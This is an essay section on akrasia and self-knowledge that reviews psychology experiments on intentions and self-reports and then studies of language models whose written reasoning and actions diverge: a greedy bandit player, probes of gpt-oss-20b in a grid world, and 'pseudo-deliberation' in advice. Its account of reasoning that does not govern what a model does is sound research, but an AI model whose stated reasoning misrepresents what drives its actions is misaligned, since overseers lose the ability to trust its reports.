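One reader of Davis's essay objected that Davis had stretched "intent" to cover every kind of optimisation. By this standard, the reader said, a man might have white skin because he intends to get more vitamin D from the sun, even if he has never heard of vitamin D. Another reader replied that we should speak of intent only where assuming a goal makes someone's behaviour considerably easier to describe, as in Dennett's intentional stance. This rules out the skin example, because the supposed intention doesn't help us predict anything the man does. But it doesn't address the first reader's other worry, that people will hear "intent"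 in its usual sense and draw unfair conclusions. Davis wants to extend "deception" and "fraud" in the same way. He finds it plausible that people would use such words to make accusations nobody can check, but says he may only care about which descriptions convey his observations most briefly. A third reader answered that brevity is not the only virtue in a definition, and that most talk about intent concerns people.

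That seems right, at least for the donor. The prospect of admiration steers his giving without his knowing it. Anyone who calls this "intent" has to add that it isn't the kind a liar has. Reductionists and critics don't need to settle whether this is intent, since both can call whatever steers his giving a goal.

### Stockings and swapped photographs

Experiments support the idea that people can be wrong about why they choose as they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

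People also reported influences that weren't there. In another study, 90 students watched a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The shoppers denied a real influence, as the donor does, while these students resemble the man at his desk, who, according to a reductionist, reports a wish to write that has no effect on his evenings.

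Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly affect a choice of that kind. They explain themselves as an observer would, as the side module explained the robot's laser. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job, rate her, and say how much various details had affected their ratings. The experimenters had varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Other people who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment.

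Both groups were accurate about what influenced judgments of the applicant's intelligence. The readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. The readers' reports correlated at only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 for judgments of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and the outsiders' guesses were about equally poor. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

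Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Two critics soon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The critics also objected to some of the statistics, and when they reanalysed the counsellor experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own thinking.

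*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper may know that she compared the weave and settled on the last pair, even if she doesn't know what made it look better. This distinction is useful but doesn't help the donor much. He may remember exactly how he weighed the museum's needs, but his friend wants to know why those needs move him only when someone prints his name.

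The stocking experiment also showed an effect of position only across the group, so we can't tell which shoppers' explanations were false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to identify individuals whose explanations were false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

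Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, as they happened. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, feeling and confidence as choices they had made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the photograph they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others said they had chosen a woman because she smiled, though the face in front of them was solemn. They were still giving the real reason for their original choice, and Johansson and colleagues count these reports as truthful.

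Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that many participants noticed but were too embarrassed to say so. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* says that the effect persists when researchers take social pressure and lack of attention into account. Hall (2010) also found the effect for tastes and smells. People detected at most a third of the swaps overall, and at most half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

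A more serious limitation is that little depended on any of these choices. A man who has told his friends for ten years that he wants to write would presumably notice if they congratulated him on wanting to sell insurance. The experiment also shows that people can make up reasons after someone has tricked them, but not how often they do so otherwise. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism.

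### A test that people passed

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, with nine features listed for each. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each participant gave to each feature, such as size or traffic, and asked participants what weights they believed they had used. The average correlation between the estimated and reported weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

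The researchers then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, although they may have used memories that the observers lacked. They also did better than experts expected. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was 0.44.

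The donor may still know himself poorly. Unlike him, the participants saw the features in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and their self-respect did not depend on how much they cared about kitchens. Morris and colleagues point out that people may prefer not to know what influences their social choices. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, think that self-knowledge fails more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because people push unwelcome thoughts away. Their view fits the stockings example, but the donor has a reason to avoid examining his motives.

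### Changing an intention to see what follows

These experiments test whether people can explain choices they have already made. To defend the man at his desk, a critic needs evidence that what people say they want helps cause what they do later.

Stated intentions predict behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53, so intentions account for 28 per cent of the variation in what people do. But a woman who has gone running every Tuesday for a year may remember this when asked about next Tuesday, and say that she intends to run. She probably will, but her habit could explain both her answer and her run, and her intention might contribute nothing. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour, which falls to 0.22 in studies that allow for past behaviour.

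Even this adjusted figure could reflect an unmeasured cause. As *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out, how well a factor predicts behaviour also doesn't tell us how much changing that factor would change behaviour. Researchers can test this better by randomly assigning people either to a programme that strengthens an intention or to a control group, so that the two groups start with similar habits on average. If the groups later behave differently, their past conduct can't be the reason.

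Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which the programme had strengthened people's intentions. They measured its effects as

$$d = \frac{\text{average with the programme} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where the standard deviation is a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. Conner and Norman describe two later reviews, one by Rhodes and Dickau of 11 experiments on physical activity and one by McDermott of 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating.

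| Experiments | Number | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many behaviours, intention changed | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Many behaviours, intention hardly changed | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Physical activity or healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In all three reviews, behaviour changed when intentions did, but by less. The 15 experiments in the second row, also from Webb and Sheeran, suggest that intentions caused only part of this change. Those programmes left intentions almost unchanged but still affected behaviour, perhaps by making people more confident. Subtracting that effect from the 0.36 in the first row leaves only 0.16. This is a crude estimate, since the programmes differed in other ways, but Webb and Sheeran's own analysis also found that intentions explained only part of the change. However, programmes that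 changed intentions more tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that intentions do influence behaviour, but less than the correlational studies had suggested.

A reductionist can say that each programme changed people's algorithms, which then produced different words and actions. That may be true, but then what people said carried information about their later behaviour that their earlier choices could not have contained. A reductionist who infers goals only from past choices would have expected people's reports to add nothing.

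The gap between intention and behaviour doesn't measure akrasia, however, because some people change their minds before the time comes and others find the gym shut. Conner and Norman mention a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions, but at only 0.27 among people with unstable ones. Much of the gap may therefore come from people who no longer intended to act.

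### One rule for claims and denials

If we always believed conduct over words, we would say that the donor wants admiration and that the man at his desk wants videos. But we could not explain the smokers who staked their deposits, and we would have to ignore the findings of the intention experiments. If we always believed sincere reports instead, we would say that the man wants to write, but we would have to treat the donor's move from the museum to the hospital as a coincidence.

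Other things being equal, we should trust a person's claim to have a goal more than his denial of one. He only has to notice a goal to be right that he has it, but he must have overlooked nothing to be right that he lacks it. Similarly, someone who says there is a mouse in his kitchen has usually seen it, while someone who says there isn't may not have looked behind the stove. We can therefore accept that one man wants to write and the other wants admiration, and that each has other goals too. Likewise, the donor probably does care about the museum.

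Saying "I want to write" or "I don't care about status" often makes a good impression, so a person may have a reason to say it whether or not it is true. We should therefore also ask whether the report predicts anything that his past conduct and his wish to look good do not. The man's claim that he wants to write does well on this test if he blocks the video sites without telling anyone.

The donor's denial could pass too. Suppose his friend shows him a list of his gifts, and he is so dismayed that he starts giving anonymously and keeps it up for years. He was wrong about his motive, but his denial also expressed a wish not to be that sort of man, and that wish affected what he did.

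### What a report can be evidence of

A speaker may infer her report from her own past conduct, as the runner did when she answered about next Tuesday. A stranger can learn something from such a report, but a friend who has watched her run all year learns nothing new. We can suspect this kind of inference when informed observers are as accurate as the speaker, as they were with the counsellor's file but not with the rented homes.

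A report may also serve some end, such as winning approval or keeping the peace. In that case it is mainly evidence of what the speaker expects from his listeners, and it will probably change when the audience does. If Hanson is right, the donor's diary doesn't rule this out, because a man who has convinced himself will write the same thing when he is alone.

Finally, a report may come from a state that helps to cause what the speaker does next. Critics of reductionism need this to be true of some reports, and the best test is to change the state and see whether conduct changes too. The intention experiments did this and found a modest average effect. We can't infer from that average what is true of the man at his desk, since the effect could be large for some people and absent for others.

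The man may say that he wants to write for several reasons at once, because he remembers having enjoyed it, because his friends approve, and because he has a plan for the evening. A listener can't tell from his sincerity which of these matters most, since many of the people who defended the wrong photograph were probably sincere too.

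## Language models that reason to one action and take another

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). Researchers can return a model to the same starting point and change one step of its reasoning, which nobody can do with the man at his desk. They can also stop it halfway through its reasoning, insert a sentence it never wrote, and read or alter the numbers inside it. In Armstrong's terms, they have white-box knowledge, which includes every internal step but no labels.

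Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a critic of reductionism can look for cases where a model's reasoning supports one action and the model takes another. As with a person's self-reports, a reductionist should expect that the reasoning won't improve predictions based on the model's earlier actions, while a critic should expect that changing the reasoning will sometimes change what the model does.

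### The button with the highest score

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested language models on a bandit task. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own average, which the model isn't told. The model has to divide its presses between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it has rarely or never tried.

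A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score. In a simple version,

$$\text{score} = \text{average payoff so far} + \sqrt{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with every press. An untried button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before it repeats any. Here is the position after three presses in one of the examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote out.

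| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Yellow | 0 | Unknown | Infinite |
| Orange | 0 | Unknown | Infinite |

UCB presses yellow or orange next. A greedy player, who considers only the buttons already tried, presses green again.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion adjustable numbers, to write down the UCB method, compute the scores and act on them. It played 64 games. In 87 per cent of its decisions, the button to which it gave the highest score was the one that really had the highest score. But it pressed the best button only 21 per cent of the time after correct reasoning, and took the greedy option 58 per cent of the time. (They also give the greedy share as 64 per cent, and the percentages may refer to all presses rather than only to those that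 followed correct reasoning. Either way, the model acted on its own correct calculation at most about a quarter of the time.)

An untried button always has the highest score, so a press can be greedy but not the best only if the model presses a button it has already tried while an untried one remains. In most of its failures, then, the model's figures gave an untried button the highest score, but the model pressed one it had already tried.

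A reductionist can describe this with one rule, that the model presses the best button it has tried. The rule predicts the greedy presses, and it also predicts the correct ones once the model has tried every button, because the best button it has tried is then the best overall. The rule leaves out the part of the calculation that favours untried buttons. But it is incomplete, because the model sometimes tries new buttons, and writing out its reasoning makes it try more of them. With ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried about six and a half when it reasoned first and two and a half when it answered at once.

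There are two reasons to hesitate before saying that the model judged one button best and pressed another. First, Schmied and colleagues counted reasoning as correct if the scores favoured the right button, without requiring the model to write that it should press that button. The scores are evidence about which button is best, but the model may never have drawn a conclusion from them. Second, UCB isn't always the better way to play. With 20 buttons, it uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once, and two of the Gemma2 models did better than UCB in games of that length. Schmied and colleagues treat this as an artefact of short games, but the models had only 50 presses, so the result still bears on which way of playing was better for them.

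### Whether the model lacks the skill

Gemma2 lacked a tendency to explore. Unlike a learner driver who can explain how to park but still hits the kerb, it doesn't seem to have lacked the skill to do what it described. To press yellow instead of green, it only had to write a different word. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27B model try every button once at the start of each game, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could choose well among buttons it knew something about.

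The smallest model that Schmied and colleagues tested, Gemma2 2B, had a problem that looks more like habit. They gave it histories in which one button was repeated up to a hundred times, whether or not its reward was high. The model then chose the repeated button 96 per cent of the time, even though the history contained a better one. The 27B model did so only 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the models' original training, in which they learn to continue text in the way it has been going.

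They then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning and actions that earned high payoffs more likely. Both models improved. The 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and when a history contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70. Adding a bonus during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. But they measured the gap between reasoning and action in the 27B model, which they didn't train this way, so these results don't show directly that training makes a model act on its own calculations.

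It is also unclear what a model gains from such training. A critic could say that it has learned to do what it already judged best, while a reductionist could say that it has acquired a liking for new buttons, which is what the bonus rewarded. The question is again whether the model has become a better planner or now has a different reward function, and the researchers can't settle it even though they know exactly how they trained the model.

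In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues trained a model to copy UCB's choices. One version learned the calculations and the presses together, and another learned only the presses. Both played about as well as UCB. A model can therefore explore sensibly without writing any reasoning about exploration, so when a model does write such reasoning, we need further evidence that it helps.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*PaperGuide*, 2026) think the same gap between reasoning and action explains why small models get stuck when they search scientific papers for answers. A model may correctly conclude that the answer is probably in another section and then repeat its last search. The researchers trained small models to draft a plan first and then follow it. This made the models more efficient, as one would expect if acting on a plan were part of the difficulty, but it would also help a model whose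 only problem was bad planning.

### A key, a door and a wall

Comparing a model's text with its actions doesn't reveal what information its network contained when it acted. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it a text map of a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On each turn they showed it the whole map and whether it was carrying the key, but not its earlier moves. It then wrote some reasoning and moved up, down, left or right. It made 3,194 moves over 200 attempts.

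The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that predict a fact from the numbers inside a network. Before the model reasoned, the probes were right in every test case about whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They identified its exact cell 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for guessing, and were within one cell 96 per cent of the time. After the model reasoned, the probes were less accurate on every measure. They were right about the key and the door about 89 per cent of the time and within one cell 61 per cent of the time.

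Okcu and colleagues also inferred the model's preferences from its moves. They assumed that each position on the map has a value for the model, and that it tends to move towards positions with higher values. Like Evans's algorithm for hungry walkers, this assumption rules out the goal of doing whatever one does, because the values attach to places. The inferred values predicted 29 per cent of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45 per cent of those it made after reasoning. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25 per cent.

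From the probes and the values, they calculated how much the model lost by moving as it did, and divided the loss into two parts:

$$\Delta = R + I$$

$I$ is the loss due to the model not knowing exactly where it is. $R$, which they call the belief-action gap, is the loss due to not making the best move given what the probes indicate it believes. Suppose the probes put an 80 per cent probability on the model being in cell A and 20 per cent on cell B. Moving right leads to a position worth 1 from either cell. Moving up leads to one worth 2 from A and 0 from B. On average, up is worth 1.6 and right is worth 1, so a model that moves right has an $R$ of 0.6. A model that knew which cell it was in and always made the best move would average 1.8, which is 0.2 more than the average for up, so $I$ is 0.2.

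The division resembles the one between acting in ignorance and acting against one's judgement. A critic hopes to find a large $R$. On average, $R$ fell from 0.47 when the model moved without reasoning to 0.27 when it reasoned first, while $I$ rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to the available information, even though the probes could recover less of that information afterwards.

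A reductionist can argue that the remaining 0.27 comes from the researchers getting the model's values wrong, rather than from a failure to pursue a goal. He has a good case, since the values they inferred predict fewer than half of the model's moves. Okcu and colleagues warn that their method recovers an inferred set of preferences, which may not be the model's own, and that a probe can find information the model never uses.

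The researchers did find that the network contains enough information to play much better. In a related test on a map with four rooms, they used the same internal numbers but fitted the values to the best moves instead of the model's actual moves, and accuracy rose from 45 to 96 per cent. But they supplied the right answers during the fitting. Containing enough information to find the best moves doesn't imply a preference for them, just as a street map can be used to find the shortest route without having any preference for it.

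The cases that sound most like akrasia came from a closer look at 13 decisions, most of them mistakes. In three of the 13, the model chose to move into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes.

Three cases are very few, and the model answered the question in a separate run, so it may have worked out where the wall was only because someone asked. The model is more like Aristotle's sleeper, who has knowledge without using it, than Davidson's man. Davidson's man had some reason to brush his teeth, whereas the model had no obvious reason to walk into a wall. We wouldn't call a person weak-willed for walking into a glass door, even if he could have told us it was there. The bandit player is a better candidate for akrasia, because the green button has given good rewards so far.

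### Putting words into the reasoning

If a model's reasoning doesn't influence its actions, a mismatch between them isn't akrasia, just as it isn't akrasia when an actor's life doesn't match his lines. Okcu and colleagues tested whether reasoning influences actions by changing the reasoning, much as the intention experiments changed people's intentions.

The researchers first stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The probability it gave to its eventual move averaged 0.35 early on and 0.92 by the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text clearly announced a move, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens. Much of the later text may therefore have had little effect on the choice.

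The written reasoning could still change the model's move. When the researchers gave the model one map with reasoning it had written about a different position, it mostly followed the reasoning. It gave the move that matched the borrowed text a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that map at most 0.17. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even above 0.95, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases, though a neutral sentence changed its choice in only about 10 per cent.

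Altering the network directly had much less effect. The researchers found a place in the network where they could measure fairly accurately how settled the model's choice was, and shifted the numbers there in a direction associated with a particular move. The model then made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than when they shifted the numbers in a random direction. They note that other alterations might have worked.

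So this model's reasoning has some effect on what it does. This gives critics only limited support, because the model may respond to any sentence that tells it what to do, whoever wrote it, just as a person might do whatever he last heard recommended without acting on his own judgement.

The content of the text may also matter. The inserted sentence named the correct move, while the bandit player's text contained scores that implied which button to press. Perhaps models are good at acting on a stated conclusion but worse at drawing one from figures. Researchers could test this on the bandit task by adding "so I should press yellow" to the end of a correct calculation. If the model then pressed yellow, it had probably gone wrong before by not reaching a conclusion. If it still pressed green, it would look more like Bratman's Sam, who says it would be best to abstain and drinks anyway.

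In each of 1,276 decisions, the move the model chose when forced to answer at the last stopping point was the one it went on to make. This match between final preference and action seems to favour reductionists. But Okcu and colleagues define the preference as what the model would choose if it had to choose now, so the result mostly shows that the model gives the same answer when asked for its move at almost the same moment. It can't show whether the model also had a competing goal that it didn't act on.

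### Values in principle and in advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values models say advice should encourage with the values their advice promotes. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone needs advice. For each situation, a model said whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Separately, it wrote the advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning. Another model then judged which values the advice promoted.

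The table shows how closely four models' advice agreed with their stated values on the same 500 situations. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning first made the agreement slightly worse in three models and slightly better in one. In GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, because the model appears to reason from principles that don't govern what it does. To reduce the mismatch, they had other models revise GPT-4o's reasoning, which raised its score only from 0.43 to 0.44. Having those models rewrite its finished advice to fit the stated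 values raised the score from 0.45 to 0.58.

However, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model acted against its values. For this measure, Rakshit and colleagues counted advice that doesn't touch on a value as neutral towards it. A model that favours encouraging benevolence in advice to a student, but then explains how to ask for an extension without mentioning benevolence, gets a lower score. People would probably get lower scores for the same reason. The judge is also imperfect, although it agreed reasonably well with human annotators.

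The scores exceed those for random answers, so a model's stated values partly predict its advice. A reductionist can reply that the situation may explain both the values and the advice, as habit might for the runner. A question about a dangerous ladder will make a model rate security highly and write about safety, even if the rating has no influence on the advice. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the stated value, keep the situation fixed, and see whether the advice changes.

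This experiment is weaker evidence of akrasia than the bandit task. Nobody asked the models whether different advice would have been better, so we don't know whether they acted against their own judgement.

### Believing what one judges unjustified

The cases so far concern action, but philosophers also discuss akrasia about belief. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) defines an agent as epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its present evidence doesn't justify that belief. Agolli imagines an AI agent that inspects some software and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion.

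It is easy to get a language model to write "the function can be exploited" in answer to one question and "my analysis does not justify that" in answer to another, simply because the questions differ. Agolli holds that this is no evidence of akrasia, because an assertion need not express a belief. We have to look at how the belief and the judgment each affect the agent's later reasoning and actions. If the agent believes the software is unsafe, it should rely on this in further reasoning and act on it. If it really judges the belief unjustified, it should qualify its report or ask someone to check.

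Agolli proposes a test that relies on researchers' access to such systems. Researchers would first alter whatever internal signal makes the agent keep its conclusion, without changing the evaluator's warning. The agent should become more or less willing to keep the conclusion, while its assessment of its own reasoning stays the same. They would then change the evaluator's record without altering the signal. This should change the assessment but not whether the agent keeps its conclusion. If both results occurred, the agent would have two states with separate grounds, rather than one state that it reports inconsistently.

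Agolli says no current system is known to work like this, but describes evidence that the parts of such a system may exist. Orgad and colleagues found that reading a model's internal numbers with a program detected the model's errors better than asking the model. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence in an answer predicted whether the model would keep that answer when someone disagreed.

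Models' reports about themselves also have some value. Agolli reports that Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks. This is Nisbett and Wilson's test with another model as the outside observer. Lindsey planted concepts in models' internal states and asked the models about them. The best models answered correctly about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable conditions.

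It is tempting to think that an agent in Agolli's position ought to give up its belief. Agolli argues that it may do better to keep it, and gives an example with numbers. Suppose that the evaluator warns the agent about 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 on faulty reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a faulty one loses a point, and dropping one earns nothing. An agent that obeys every warning scores 0, and one that ignores them all scores −800. Now suppose the agent keeps a conclusion only when it has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the faulty ones. It scores

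$$95 - 45 = 50$$

The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has some other evidence. It approves 39 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps and rejects 101. Of those 101, 57 are sound and 44 are faulty, so forcing the agent to drop them all would reduce its score to 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 cases overall, but it does badly on these 101 because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal usually means that the reasoning was sound.

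If the numbers were different, the self-assessment would be right and the agent would just be stubborn. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that someone has paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. In its self-assessment the agent rejects this conclusion, this time correctly, but keeps it anyway. The two agents' conflicts look the same from the outside, but only the auditing agent should change its mind, so, as with the man at his desk, the conflict alone doesn't tell us where the mistake is.

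### One agent or two processes

Of all these cases, the bandit player comes closest to meeting Davidson's conditions for akrasia. It can press any of the buttons, and it often presses a different one from the one its text favours. But its scores may not amount to a judgement about what is best, and it isn't clear whether it presses green intentionally, that is, for a reason, or because it tends to repeat what has gone well.

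There may also be no single agent that both makes the judgement and acts against it. Perhaps one process in the network does the arithmetic, and another picks the button and is only weakly influenced by the first. The model would then be more like Alexander's robot with its ashamed side module than like Davidson's man. Agolli accepts that an apparently akratic system may be two processes whose outputs conflict. This matters to the critic, whose argument needs one agent that has a goal and fails to act on it. It may not matter much to an engineer, who still has to decide which output to trust.

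The comparison with the side module is imperfect because the module couldn't affect the laser. In a language model, the same network writes the reasoning and picks the action, and the experiments on gpt-oss-20b show that the written reasoning can change which action it picks. They don't show that the model holds itself to its own conclusions.

A model's response to the conflict between its reasoning and its actions would be better evidence of its goals. Gemma2 27B played nearly as well as UCB when researchers made it try every button first, a rule that works much like a commitment device. None of these experiments let a model choose whether to have such a rule imposed. Suppose a model could read the record of its earlier games and then give up part of its winnings to have the rule imposed. A reductionist who had inferred from its presses that it likes familiar buttons wouldn't expect it to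 make this trade. If it did so only when the record showed that it had ignored its own calculations, and refused to give up as much for rules that wouldn't help, a critic would have a much better reason to say that it had wanted to explore all along. Researchers could then delete the calculations from the record and test whether the same model still made the trade.
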